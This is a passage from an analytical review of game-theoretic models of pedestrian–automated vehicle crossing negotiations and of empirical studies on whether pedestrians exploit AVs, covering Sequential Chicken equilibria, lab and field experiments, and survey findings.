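| **Pedestrian fast** | *v*(*x* − 2, *y* − 2) | *v*(*x* − 2, *y* − 1) |
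| **Pedestrian slow** | *v*(*x* − 1, *y* − 2) | *v*(*x* − 1, *y* − 1) |

With half a second added for any player who slows down, this is an ordinary two-by-two game. Its equilibrium gives the probability that each player yields. The average loss at equilibrium is *v*(*x*, *y*), which is then used in the tables for positions further out. A computer can calculate the values for every position this way before the vehicle sets off.

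Suppose both players are at five squares. If both go fast, they reach three squares, where each loses 50.25 seconds on average. If both slow down, they reach four squares, where the same method gives an average loss of 33.9 seconds each, plus the half second each lost by slowing down. If only one slows down, that player loses half a second and the other loses nothing. If *q* is the probability that the other player slows down, a player therefore loses an average of 50.25(1 − *q*) seconds by going fast and 0.5 + 33.9*q* seconds by slowing down. These are equal when *q* is about 59%.

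The next table extends to larger distances and adds a second case, in which a crash counts as a loss of only 3 seconds. It leaves out the even distances, where the numbers fluctuate slightly because a yielding player has to slow down twice to avoid a crash.

| Squares from the crossing | Chance of yielding this turn, crash cost 3 seconds | Chance of yielding this turn, crash cost 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
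| 15 | 4% | 27% |
| 13 | 6% | 39% |
| 11 | 10% | 50% |
| 9 | 17% | 56% |
| 7 | 26% | 59% |
| 5 | 37% | 59% |
| 3 | 42% | 50% |

Players yield more as they get closer because insisting becomes more dangerous. At 15 squares, two players who both go fast still have several turns in which one of them can yield, so the pedestrian is willing to go even if the vehicle seldom yields. At five squares, a second mistake would be fatal, so the pedestrian is willing to go only if the vehicle is quite likely to yield. Each player's chance of yielding therefore has to rise to keep the other indifferent between going and yielding.

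Soni and Fox describe this chance as rising gradually towards one half, which is what happens when a crash counts as a loss of 3 seconds. When a crash counts as a loss of 100 seconds, the chance climbs to nearly 60% and then drops back to one half at the last choice. This is because two players who both slow down at five squares may get two more turns to choose differently, while two who both go fast get only one. Both slowing down is therefore safer than both going fast until the final choice, when either leads to a crash.

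As soon as one player goes slow while the other goes fast, the contest is decided, even though the slower player loses only half a second. The player in front is then better off going fast whatever the other does. The player behind can see this and has nothing to gain by catching up. From an odd number of squares, both then go fast the whole way and the leader passes first.

### Why some risk of a crash remains

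Each player must always keep some chance of not yielding. If a vehicle always yielded by the time it was five squares from the crossing, a pedestrian who knew this would go fast until then and win every time, just as they would against an AV that always stops. Because both players keep some chance of not yielding, occasionally neither yields in time.

If a crash counts as a loss of 100 seconds, two players who start 15 squares out and follow the equilibrium strategy will crash in about one encounter in 285. If it counts as a loss of 3 seconds, they will crash in about one in 13. Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal, the best behaviour for both sides must include some chance of letting a collision happen.

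That conclusion depends on which equilibria Fox and colleagues chose to consider. Like the one-shot game, Sequential Chicken also has equilibria in which one particular side always yields and nobody crashes. They set these aside when the players are identical, because two strangers at equal distances can't tell who should give way without a priority rule or a local custom. The remaining risk comes from the lack of a convention, not from dividing the approach into steps. Many real crossings have a convention, as the counts from Milwaukee and Minnesota suggest, so the model fits best where the custom is weak or the two sides disagree about it.

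### When one side has more to lose

In the game described so far, both players lose equally in a crash. Soni and Fox write that if one player is stronger, as a car is, that player becomes less likely to yield, while the weaker one yields exactly as often as before, so the stronger player wins more often. Camara and Fox (2022) had described the same extension in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*. They agree that the stronger player benefits, but in their account it is the weaker player whose behaviour changes, by yielding more.

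The mixed equilibrium of the one-shot game contradicts both, because each side's chance of going depends on what the *other* side stands to lose, and rises as that loss shrinks. Suppose that in the first payoff table the pedestrian still loses 100 seconds in a crash but the vehicle loses only 10. The vehicle still goes once in 49 encounters, while the pedestrian's chance of going rises to 2/(10 − 2), or one in four.

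This is because the group doesn't always use the mixed equilibrium. Fox and colleagues choose between equilibria with a rule called meta-strategy convergence, which Camara, Cosar and colleagues set out step by step in *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*. The rule first discards any equilibrium that is worse for both players than another and, where possible, any that treats the players differently. It then averages the strategies in those that remain. Finally, each player repeatedly picks the best reply to the other's average behaviour so far until their choices settle, a procedure known as fictitious play.

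With equal players, the first step leaves only the mixed equilibrium. With unequal players, every equilibrium treats them differently, so all three stay in the average. In the example, the pedestrian starts out going 42% of the time and the vehicle 34%. The pedestrian should go only if the vehicle goes less than about 2% of the time, and the vehicle should go only if the pedestrian goes less than 25% of the time. Both therefore begin by yielding, and both averages fall. The pedestrian's average drops below 25% while the vehicle's is still around 20%, so the vehicle starts to go and its average climbs again. Because the vehicle's average never falls below about 2%, the pedestrian keeps yielding. The procedure ends with the vehicle always going and the pedestrian always waiting.

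Soni and Fox are therefore right that the stronger player wins, provided that the players choose their equilibrium by this rule. But the weaker player's behaviour does not stay the same, as they claim, at least in the one-shot game. Camara and Fox's account is closer to correct. In the mixed equilibrium, strength gives no advantage. The rule's prediction looks more like a real street than the mixed equilibrium does, since most pedestrians let the car go first, but it depends on an assumption about how people settle on an equilibrium that the game of chicken alone doesn't imply.

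Camara and Fox conclude that if other people yield to whoever would suffer less in a crash, a heavy SUV can be a rational purchase for someone whose time is valuable. The advantage lasts until everyone else buys one too, and Camara and Fox suggest taxing such vehicles to prevent this arms race.

### Board games, footsteps and virtual cars

The model can't predict much without a crash cost. Between 2018 and 2021, Fanta Camara, Charles Fox and their colleagues at the universities of Leeds and Lincoln ran a series of experiments to estimate one. They computed the equilibrium for many combinations of crash cost and value of time, then chose the combination that made people's actual moves most probable. Only the ratio between the two numbers seemed to matter. Since people sometimes make moves that no equilibrium would include, the researchers also allowed for a share of random moves.

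In the first experiment, Camara and colleagues had 16 people play a board game in pairs, with each player starting ten squares from the crossing. On every turn, both players secretly picked a card marked 1 or 2, then revealed their cards and moved at the same time. They were told to avoid a collision and to get across first, as if commuting to the office. After three games, each pair played three more for chocolates: two for the first player across, one for the second, and none for either if they collided.

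Collisions became more common when players could win chocolates, and the average gap between the two players fell from 1.37 squares to 1.13. In both versions, the best-fitting crash cost was close to zero. Camara and colleagues suspected that players saw the game as a contest to win instead of a journey to finish. The prizes probably contributed, because the player who would otherwise have come second had only one chocolate to lose in a collision.

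Next, Camara and colleagues had 18 staff and students from Lincoln's computer science department play the game by walking along squares 0.4 metres wide. The players still chose their moves with cards, and an experimenter called a turn about every two seconds. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, tracked their positions. In the fitted model, a crash was as bad as a delay of two-thirds of a turn. About 11% of the moves looked random, which the researchers took as a sign that the model described people well. But each player had only two moves to choose from and saw them laid out as a game, so the good fit is weak evidence of how people behave unprompted.

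The third experiment used no cards. Camara, Cosar and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles*, started pairs of people 6 metres from the crossing, said "go" and let them walk as they liked. The researchers then divided the movements into turns of 0.09 seconds and counted any speed above 1 metre per second as fast. Nine pairs made five crossings each, but tracking errors left only 14 usable games, from six of the pairs. The walkers appeared to value avoiding a crash about as much as saving half a turn, or roughly 0.045 seconds.

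People in these experiments had little reason to fear colliding with a colleague in a university building. Virtual reality let the researchers replace the colleague with a car. *Towards game theoretic AV controllers* (Camara, Dickinson and colleagues, 2019) put 11 people in headsets about 4 metres from the path of a virtual car, which started 40 metres away. The car used Sequential Chicken to choose between 30 km/h and 15 km/h every 0.02 seconds. At the higher speed it would reach the crossing in 4.8 seconds, not much later than someone walking at a metre per second, so it was unclear who would cross first.

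Most people gave way at once. Participants crossed ahead of the car in nine of 55 encounters. The researchers noted that participants slowed down as soon as they saw the car and weren't playing the game optimally. The researchers' model fit this behaviour best when a crash counted as much as losing 7.5 turns.

Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, seem to have reanalysed the same 55 encounters, since the participants match in number, age and sex. They counted six crossings instead of nine, and their best fit assigned a penalty of 330 to a crash and a value of zero to a turn of time. Taken literally, that means people would wait forever to avoid being hit. Camara and colleagues interpreted it as meaning that avoiding a crash was worth at least 330 turns, and warned that they might not be able to distinguish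 330 from infinity with their data.

The researchers ran two more experiments. In one, nine people faced the same car and crossed first in 12 of 130 encounters. In the other, six people on a path through a park met a small vehicle that could slow to 4 km/h, and they crossed first in 30 of 88. The researchers attribute the difference to the lower speed, although the scenery and the vehicle had also changed. The fitted values were 330 and zero in both experiments, even though people crossed first nearly four times as often in the park, so the estimate has probably reached the limit of what the data can show.

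Converting the results into seconds makes them easier to compare.

| Experiment | People | Fitted crash cost | In seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | 16 | about zero | about 0 |
| Squares on the floor | 18 | two-thirds of a turn | about 1.3 |
| Free walking | 18, with 14 usable games | half a turn | about 0.04 |
| Virtual reality, 2019 analysis | 11 | 7.5 turns | 0.15 |
| Virtual reality, 2021 analysis | 11, 9 and 6, with some overlap | 330 turns or more | at least 6.6 |

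The estimates don't rise steadily as the setting becomes more realistic. The people who walked freely appear to care less about a collision than those who moved on command, mainly because the researchers chose much shorter turns. Camara and Fox's review gives another figure for the walking pairs, about 3 seconds, which doesn't follow from either ratio. The crossing counts show, without any model, that the virtual car made people more cautious. How much people care about avoiding a crash is much less certain, because two analyses of what seem to be the same encounters differ by a factor of more than 40.

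### A real vehicle that plays the game

Soni and Fox were the first to try Sequential Chicken with people on foot and a real AV. Their vehicle, OpenPodcar2, carries one passenger, and they limited it to 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking speed. To make the contest even, they had the 27 volunteers walk with one foot on every tile, which slowed them by a factor of about 3.5. Each volunteer made 20 crossings, which took one or two minutes each. Because the number of crossings was fixed, volunteers who wanted to leave sooner had a reason to hurry.

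Twice a second, the vehicle's software estimated when it and the pedestrian would each reach the point where their paths crossed. If one would be clear before the other arrived, the vehicle carried on. Otherwise, the software looked up the equilibrium for their positions and chose "fast" or "slow" at random, using the equilibrium's probabilities. Choosing "slow" halved the vehicle's speed. The software treated a crash as equivalent to losing 100 seconds. The volunteers' printed instructions explained that the vehicle would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to pass first.

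Soni and Fox had to hide the pedestrian from the systems that would normally make the vehicle stop for an obstacle, so that it could play the game. They relied instead on an experimenter in the passenger seat, who held down a switch throughout each crossing and could cut power to the motors by releasing it. The volunteers knew about the experimenter and knew that an emergency stop would count as their own "death" and a failed crossing.

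The vehicle recorded 5,773 data points, of which 572 were conflicts in which both sides would have arrived at about the same time. The pedestrian won 57% of these and the vehicle 43%. After each crossing, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the pedestrian had lost, to produce as many close contests as possible. This procedure pushes the result towards an even split, so the 57% is not a measure of how assertive people are around AVs.

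The pedestrians' behaviour as they approached is more informative. At 4 metres from the crossing hardly any had yielded, and by the end almost all had, unless the vehicle yielded first. The model produces the same S-shaped curve, but so would many simpler ones, since it's hard to think of a theory in which people become less willing to yield as a vehicle gets closer. Soni and Fox didn't test a rival model, though they have published the data so that others can.

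The model makes more specific predictions about where people yield, and Soni and Fox used these to estimate the crash cost. Their pedestrian squares were 0.2 metres long, and a turn lasted about a second. In the worked table, a player with a crash cost of 100 seconds has a 27% chance of yielding at 15 squares, or 3 metres. A player with a crash cost of 3 seconds reaches that chance only at about 7 squares, or 1.4 metres. The volunteers yielded late, and a crash cost of 3 seconds fitted their behaviour best.

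### Why only three seconds?

Nobody would walk into traffic to save 3 seconds, but several features of the experiment help to explain the low figure. A vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second is unlikely to hurt anyone, and the volunteers knew that a person on board would cut the power if they were in danger. Soni and Fox suggest a third reason: in the model, any time both players spend in the crash region counts as a crash, even if they never touch. Part of the 3 seconds may therefore reflect the discomfort of a close pass, which people accept far more readily than a collision.

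If people were calm because the vehicle was slow and supervised, they would behave quite differently in front of a normal car, but if they were mainly avoiding discomfort, they might behave similarly on a real street. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the speed, the operator and the size of the crash region never changed. Soni and Fox propose that future models use separate penalties for contact and closeness.

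Another problem with the estimate is that the fit assumes both sides consider a crash equally bad and play the resulting equilibrium. The vehicle was playing as if a crash were as bad as losing 100 seconds, which makes it yield early and often. Based on the worked table, a pedestrian who started 15 squares out and went fast on every turn would collide with it in only about 0.8% of encounters. If a collision were really as bad as losing 3 seconds for that pedestrian, the average loss would be about 0.02 seconds, compared with half a second for yielding, so the pedestrian should never yield.

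Yet the volunteers slowed down immediately in 26% of the conflicts, and the vehicle won 43% of them. Either the volunteers hadn't worked out how readily it would give way, or a collision mattered to them more than the estimate implies. Soni and Fox acknowledge the mismatch and note that real drivers and pedestrians don't know how bad a crash would be for the other either. The 3-second estimate therefore gives the curve that best fits the data, but it is a poor guide to how much the volunteers cared about being hit.

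Soni and Fox call their study the first real-world validation of the virtual reality results. It supports the general idea that people negotiate by adjusting their speed, but the two sets of results disagree on the crash cost. The estimate from the virtual car was at least 6.6 seconds, possibly with no upper limit.

The model also fails in the last metre. It predicts that someone who gets that close without a decision will yield about half the time, while almost all the volunteers yielded. As the worked example shows, the model makes this prediction because both players have to keep moving, so slowing down is no safer than going fast if the other player slows down too. A real pedestrian can stop dead or step off the line, as at least one volunteer did. When stopping is possible, yielding at the last moment is nearly always safe, so it makes sense that people choose it. Soni and Fox also suggest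 that some volunteers froze in surprise.

They consider the misfit unimportant in practice because people rarely get so close before someone yields. That is fair if the aim is to predict who goes first, but the misfit matters for safety, because collisions happen in the last metre and the model's predicted crash rates depend on the choices it gets wrong. If players can stop, the real rate should be lower than the model's, at least at walking pace. A car at 30 miles an hour can't stop within a metre, so the model may describe the end of its approach better than the end of OpenPodcar2's.

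The vehicle didn't hit anyone, but the experimenter had to make three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. The volunteers involved all told Soni and Fox that they had been deliberately testing whether the experimenter would stop the vehicle, and that they wouldn't have been so aggressive without that safeguard. The software could contest the crossing, but these volunteers were playing against the experimenter, who was certain to yield.

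## Do pedestrians take advantage of automated vehicles?

Soni and Fox's volunteers were in an experiment and knew that someone could cut the power. Members of the public have encountered AVs on ordinary streets since at least 2014, at first mostly slow shuttles on trial routes. Researchers watching these encounters saw little of the behaviour Millard-Ball predicted. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because pedestrians exploit an AV only if they take priority that they would not take from a human driver, and hardly any of these studies observed human drivers at the same place.

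### Shuttles in France and Greece

Mercedes and Volvo were worried early on that people would "bully" a car if they could tell it was driving itself, according to *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019). Madigan and colleagues analysed about 23 hours of video from CityMobil2, a European project that ran driverless shuttles at 7 to 14 km/h in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. The footage dates from March 2015 and early 2016, so it shows how people treated what was then a very new kind of vehicle.

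Coders logged each time someone entered a shuttle's path within about 5 metres of the shuttle, or stopped or changed course because of it. They sorted 516 of these interactions into five types.

| What the other road user did | La Rochelle | Trikala |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed in front of the shuttle | 61 | 125 |
| Travelled alongside it | 140 | 85 |
| Changed course | 27 | 36 |
| Stopped to let it pass | 15 | 22 |
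| "Tested" it | 2 | 3 |

The study's coders found five tests, in which people deliberately stepped in front of the shuttles, or one every 4.7 hours. Later papers have cited the study as showing about one every three hours. That figure comes from a sentence about near misses, and the later papers probably confused the two counts. It is also wrong for near misses, since 14 in 23 hours is one every hour and 40 minutes.

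Most of the near misses did not involve people testing the shuttle. They included a woman with a pram who had her back to the shuttle, a group slow to move from a corner, and a car reversing out of a garage. Five of the nine in Trikala happened at pedestrian crossings, where people would expect any vehicle to give way. Only one, in which a man jumped out at dusk, looks as if it might have been deliberate.

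In the five tests, a teenage girl stuck out her leg as the shuttle approached, two men jumped in front of it to see whether it would stop, two teenage boys ran back and forth ahead of it, and another man seemed to be communicating with the operator. Five tests are too few to give a reliable rate. If such events happen independently, the count is compatible with a long-run average between one every 2 hours and one every 14 hours.

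*Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2023) errs in the other direction. It says the CityMobil2 study found no evidence that people would change path or stop to give the shuttles priority, but the table lists 63 changes of course and 37 stops. In Trikala, people stopped for the shuttle more often than expected at zebra crossings, where they should have had priority. Madigan and colleagues conclude that people generally kept to their existing habits as long as the shuttle behaved as they expected.

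That conclusion is plausible, but the videos can't establish it, because nobody filmed human-driven vehicles on the same routes. The 186 people who crossed in front of a shuttle might have done the same in front of a van moving at jogging pace.

### Pods beside the Thames

Hulse set out to test Millard-Ball's prediction directly. In 2018, four electric pods carried passengers along a path in Greenwich, London, that only pedestrians and cyclists had used until then. The pods travelled at about 15 km/h and had the word "driverless" on their sides. A steward rode inside each one, hidden by reflective windows. Before the trial, Hulse surveyed 267 people who lived or worked in the area. They rated a pedestrian's risk of injury about the same around AVs as around human-driven vehicles, which suggests that they didn't expect to be able to take advantage of AVs.

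Observers then watched 66 pedestrians who reached an unmarked crossing place as a pod approached. Of these, 32 crossed in front of the pod, 27 stepped out but walked round behind it, and seven waited. Just over half of those who crossed in front had 10 metres or less to spare, which is about 2.4 seconds at the pod's speed.

Hulse describes this as initial boldness that diminished, meaning that within a crossing, people who had set off confidently adjusted their path or speed when the pod came closer. The observers didn't follow anyone from one encounter to the next, so the finding doesn't describe a change over the weeks of the trial.

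Whether 32 out of 66 is a lot depends on the comparison. Hulse points out that 89% of the pedestrians didn't wait before stepping out, compared with 60 to 65% in earlier studies of ordinary cars at unmarked crossing places. On that measure, people were bolder around the pods. But the earlier studies observed multi-lane roads, where people have good reason to hesitate longer than on a riverside path with one slow pod coming. Shared spaces, where designers have removed kerbs and markings so that people and cars mix, are a fairer comparison. Hulse's literature review gives figures for three of them, which can be compared with the share of Greenwich pedestrians who crossed in front.

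| Place | Vehicles | Share of encounters in which the pedestrian went first |
|---|---|---|
| Street in New Zealand, before conversion to shared space | Human-driven | 9% |
| The same street, after conversion | Human-driven | 52–53% |
| Station car park in Leeds | Human-driven | 65% |
| Shared street in Ashford, Kent | Human-driven | 48% |
| Greenwich path | Automated pods | 48% |

The studies defined priority in slightly different ways, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, pedestrians in Greenwich got priority over the pods no more often than pedestrians elsewhere got it over human drivers. In New Zealand, where all the drivers were human, a new street layout raised the share of pedestrians who got priority from 9% to over half. A researcher who compared pods on a shared path with cars on an ordinary road could easily mistake the effect of the layout for an effect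 of automation.

People gave way more often when they met a pod travelling along the path. Of those it approached head-on, 95% moved aside, as did 73% of those it approached from behind. Hulse recorded 264 of these passing encounters, including some in which the person overtook the pod, and someone deliberately blocked it in only one. In that case, a young man noticed a pod behind him and stayed in front, so that it had to follow him slowly. He eventually swore or shouted at it, made a rude gesture and let it through. Another man made a pod stop by pressing his face against its window, and looked in, apparently delighted.

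Hulse concludes that Millard-Ball's prediction was not borne out, but allows that people may change their behavior as they gain experience. The data support that conclusion for one slow vehicle in its first weeks. They are weaker evidence about streets, because the prediction concerns people who would normally wait for a car, and nobody had ever had to wait for one on this path.

### A hidden driver and a junction in Oslo

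In *Ghost Driver* (2016), an older experiment at Stanford University, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues made a human-driven Volkswagen look automated by dressing the driver as a car seat and adding fake sensors and "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers. A colleague radioed the driver when someone was approaching a crosswalk, so that the car would arrive at the same moment. Cameras recorded 67 interactions, 49 at the crosswalk and 18 at a roundabout used by cyclists. Of the 30 people interviewed afterwards, 26 believed the car was driving itself.

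Almost everyone crossed normally. Two people walked round the car to avoid passing in front of it, both on a day when the driver had been told to stop and then briefly start again. This is good evidence that pedestrians can manage without eye contact, but poor evidence about whether they take advantage of automated vehicles, because pedestrians at that crosswalk already had the right of way and most drivers leaving a car park would have stopped for them. The study also had no session with a visible driver for comparison.

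Researchers in Oslo filmed automated shuttles at a T-junction for 220 hours and identified 83 encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and overtaking vehicles. They reported that some road users took advantage of the shuttles' defensive driving style. They also warned that the shuttles' frequent hard stops could injure passengers or lead to a rear-end collision. A person who cuts in front of a shuttle may therefore put others at risk even when it stops in time.

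### Robotaxis at ordinary speeds

Robotaxis, which are AVs that carry paying passengers in ordinary city traffic, are a much better test than shuttles because they travel faster. Pedestrians who misjudge a vehicle moving at jogging pace can usually step out of the way, which is much harder at 30 miles an hour. No controlled study appears to have compared how pedestrians behave around robotaxis and human-driven cars at these speeds. The closest studies use recordings made for other purposes.

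*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) used 11-second traffic recordings from six American cities. The AV was the recording car, which carried conspicuous sensors, and the researchers counted every other vehicle as human-driven. They selected encounters in which a pedestrian and a vehicle crossed paths and came close to colliding. They then trained one computer model of pedestrian behavior on the encounters with the AV and another on those with human drivers. The simulated pedestrians in the AV model reacted sooner, crossed more slowly and yielded more often than those in the other model.

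This looks like wariness, but it has other possible explanations. If the AV drove differently from the cars around it, people may have been responding to its driving rather than to its automation. The yielding rates also come from simulated encounters, so any mistakes in the models would affect them. And selecting near-collisions could hide exploitation, because the data would leave out a pedestrian who takes advantage of an AV by stepping out far enough ahead that it can brake gently.

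A smaller set of recordings from Washington, DC, suggests the same. Elayan and Kontar (2025), in *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, used overhead video of four junctions with traffic lights to study vehicles turning left across pedestrians' paths. They searched for pedestrians who set off, slowed down and then sped up again while a turning vehicle was within 15 metres. They found 23 such hesitations, 14 in front of human-driven vehicles and nine in front of AVs.

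Nine hesitations is a high number given how few AVs there were. The dataset contains 28, each of which made at most four left turns, so pedestrians hesitated at least once in every 12 or so of the AVs' turns. The AVs began to slow earlier and more smoothly than human drivers, who often slowed visibly near the stop line. Elayan and Kontar suggest that pedestrians hesitated because the AVs' slowing was harder to recognise as yielding. People who hesitate for that reason are not exploiting the AV's caution, because they haven't recognised it. But overhead video can't show whether the pedestrians knew which cars were automated.

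*Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) examines in more detail how people speed up or slow down while crossing in front of an AV. This detail helps engineers predict a pedestrian's next step, but without comparable encounters with human drivers, it can't show whether the pedestrian would have let a human driver go first.

Robotaxis also don't always yield. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* summarises an article by the journalist Geoffrey Fowler, who recorded more than a dozen Waymo robotaxis driving past in one week when he stepped onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. This is one person's record at one crossing, with no count of the cars that did stop and no comparison with human drivers. It still matters to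 Millard-Ball's argument, because someone who has seen robotaxis drive past people at a crosswalk has a sensible reason to let the next one pass.

Reporters have so far covered deliberate blocking more than researchers have. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes an act of vandalism that left a Waymo passenger helpless and in danger. Anyone who wants to trap a vehicle can use the same knowledge as a pedestrian in a hurry, that it will not drive into a person standing in front of it, although vandals aren't trying to cross the road and so aren't playing chicken over who goes first. The passenger, who can't take the wheel, then bears the consequences, but the payoff table for the crossing doesn't include the passenger. News reports show that people attack robotaxis, but not how often, or whether the attackers would have left a human driver alone.

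### What people say they would do

Surveys and simulators allow fairer comparisons than street studies do, because researchers can show everyone the same encounter and change only the kind of vehicle. However, participants are in no danger of being hit, so they may not respond as they would on a real street.

The survey most favourable to Millard-Ball comes from Australia. As Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Wait or cross?*, Zhao and colleagues (2022) asked 493 people online about crossing in risky situations. Respondents trusted AVs more than human drivers, saw less risk in crossing in front of them and had a more positive attitude to doing so. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) goes further in its account of the same survey, stating that respondents' belief that AVs would yield "prompted pedestrians to engage in riskier behavior". But respondents only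 reported what they would do, and the survey did not observe them crossing.

Feng and colleagues (2024) showed videos of simulated traffic to 589 people in China and found that those who trusted AVs more were also more willing to cross in front of them. Because this compares people with different levels of trust, it doesn't show whether pedestrians are more willing to cross in front of AVs than in front of human drivers. People who trust AVs may be more relaxed about all traffic.

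In contrast, *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025) reports a survey in which pedestrians described themselves as more cautious in front of automated vehicles than manually driven ones in two of three scenarios. The researchers suggest that the third scenario differed because people expect AVs to follow traffic rules more strictly. If so, pedestrians might be bold in front of AVs where the rules favour them and timid elsewhere, and a survey about only one kind of crossing would not show this difference.

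Trust doesn't always make people cross, either. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues (2019) asked 55 people in the Netherlands whether they would cross a virtual street in front of approaching vehicles. Ye and colleagues report that participants who recognised a vehicle as automated said they trusted it more but were less inclined to cross. Hulse reports that, with a 4-second gap in front of a slow vehicle, more than half would cross in front of a human-driven car, but most would not cross in front of an AV. When the vehicles went twice as fast, over three-quarters would cross in front of either kind. People seem to have judged the gap by its distance, which was about 11 metres at the lower speed and 22 metres at the higher one. The kind of vehicle made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for speed, gap and type of crossing.

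*Autonomy bias* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024) best isolates the effect of automation itself. The researchers had 1,133 people in British Columbia rate eight short videos of pedestrians and cars at crosswalks without signals. All the cars had human drivers, but the researchers told each participant that a randomly chosen half were self-driving, so any consistent difference in the ratings had to come from the label.

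The label made people slightly less comfortable on average. A car labelled self-driving would have had to leave an extra 0.4 seconds between itself and the pedestrian to get the same comfort rating. Opinions appeared to vary widely, with 41% of people biased against self-driving cars by at least a second and 34% biased in favour by at least that much. Gill and colleagues calculate that the cars would need to leave 3.7 extra seconds to make 85% of people as comfortable as they are now.

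Much of that variation is probably noise. Each person rated only eight videos, and the typical error in one person's estimated comfort bias was about four-fifths as large as the spread across all participants. Only 13.5% of participants had a comfort bias that was statistically distinguishable from zero. The small average effect is more reliable, and it is opposite to what we would expect if pedestrians exploited automated vehicles. However, the participants were judging the comfort of a stranger in a video, and a person who finds self-driving cars unsettling can still walk in front of one when in a hurry.

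In the largest recent crossing experiment, Ye and colleagues showed 603 people in China a simulated convoy of nine automated trucks travelling at 20 km/h, with no human-driven vehicles for comparison. The gaps between the trucks grew from 2 seconds to 9, and participants pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. They accepted a gap of 5.35 seconds on average, and about one in ten accepted 3 seconds or less. Those who trusted automated trucks more saw less risk in crossing, and perceived risk was the strongest influence on the gap they chose.

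The gaps always came in order from shortest to longest, so a participant who was slow to decide ended up with a longer gap, just as a cautious one did. The trucks also never slowed down, so participants could only look for a space between them and could not make a truck yield. The experiment measures how people cross in front of automated trucks that keep going, which is nearly the opposite of the situation Millard-Ball describes.

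Findings also conflict on which people are likely to exploit AVs, which matters because a small minority could cause most of the trouble. According to the review by Ye and colleagues, in an American virtual reality experiment with 30 people, those who often broke traffic rules on purpose were more cautious around AVs. But Rad and colleagues (2020) found that people who reported more violations were less likely to yield to AVs.

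### Telling exploitation from trust, novelty and play

Even a perfect count of people walking in front of AVs would not show why they did it. They may be exploiting the AV, exercising a legal right, satisfying their curiosity or showing off to friends. These motives affect traffic differently, and researchers could tell many of them apart by recording a few more details.

Legal priority is one such detail. In Milwaukee, pedestrians have the right of way at crosswalks, but drivers failed to yield five times out of six. If AVs always yielded there and pedestrians no longer waited for them, the pedestrians would be taking priority that they don't take from human drivers, which fits the definition of exploitation. But the law already gives them that priority, and the AV would lose no more time than a law-abiding driver. A pedestrian who steps out where the vehicle has priority, however, imposes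 a delay that the law doesn't require. A study that pools both kinds of crossing can't show whether pedestrians are taking advantage of AVs or only using the right of way they already had.

Researchers should also record how much room the AV has to stop when a pedestrian steps out. A pedestrian who steps out beyond the AV's stopping distance may be rude, but is right to trust that it can stop. The danger is that AVs could make people careless enough to step out closer than that, when the vehicle can't stop in time. This would show up as shorter accepted gaps, even if the total number of people crossing stayed the same.

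Play is easiest to recognise by what the person gains. Millard-Ball's pedestrian goes first to save time. The boys who ran back and forth in La Rochelle saved none, the man with his face against the pod's window lost some, and the young man in Greenwich who made the pod follow him did not get anywhere sooner. People may keep doing such things for fun or out of resentment, but they have no reason to do them every morning on the way to work. Going first could become a much more widespread habit if it saved 10 seconds at every crossing.

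Novelty is harder to rule out because it can make pedestrians either more or less likely to get in a vehicle's way. At Stanford, some pedestrians stopped to take photographs. In Greenwich, the unfamiliar pods may have made people move aside more readily than they would for a car. Both reactions should fade as AVs become ordinary. A study done in the first weeks of a trial could therefore overestimate or underestimate exploitation, depending on whether people are mainly curious or nervous.

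Separating the effects of automation and driving style would take a more deliberate experiment. Researchers could send identical cars through the same crossing, some with a visible driver and some apparently without one. Half of each group would always yield, and the rest would drive as people usually do. If pedestrians went first more often in front of the cars that always yielded, with or without a visible driver, they would be responding to how the cars drove. If they went first more often only when a car appeared to have no driver, they would be acting on their beliefs about AVs.

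Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If pedestrians went first in 15% of encounters with human drivers, roughly the rate at which drivers yielded at the median Minnesota site, and in 20% of encounters with AVs, researchers would need about 900 encounters with each kind of vehicle to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With 66 of each, the number of crossings Hulse observed, they could reliably detect only a difference of more than 20 percentage points, so they could find no effect even if pedestrians went first noticeably more often with AVs than with other cars.

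### What people learn from repeated encounters

The most important thing these studies did not measure is how the same people's behavior changes as they gain experience. Millard-Ball's argument is about a pedestrian who knows that the AV will stop, but most of the people in these studies were meeting one for the first or second time. The shuttles in La Rochelle and Trikala had been running for about four months before filming, so some residents may have been used to them. Still, Madigan and colleagues expected that many people in their videos had met a shuttle only once or twice.

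A simple calculation suggests that experience matters much more for slow vehicles than for fast ones. Suppose a pedestrian starts with no idea how reliable a vehicle is and treats every possible failure rate as equally likely. After seeing it stop *n* times for someone in its path, without a failure, they should put the chance that it fails next time at

1/(*n* + 2)

This is known as Laplace's rule of succession. Crossing is worthwhile when that chance is below the earlier threshold, *g*/(*g* + *C*).

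If being bumped by a shuttle moving at walking pace counts as a loss of 1,000 seconds, a pedestrian should accept a failure rate of up to about 1 in 101 to save 10 seconds. Establishing that rate takes 100 stops, which a commuter who sees two stops a day would observe in ten working weeks. For a robotaxi at full speed, with a collision counted as a loss of a million seconds, it takes about 100,000 stops, or 200 years of commuting.

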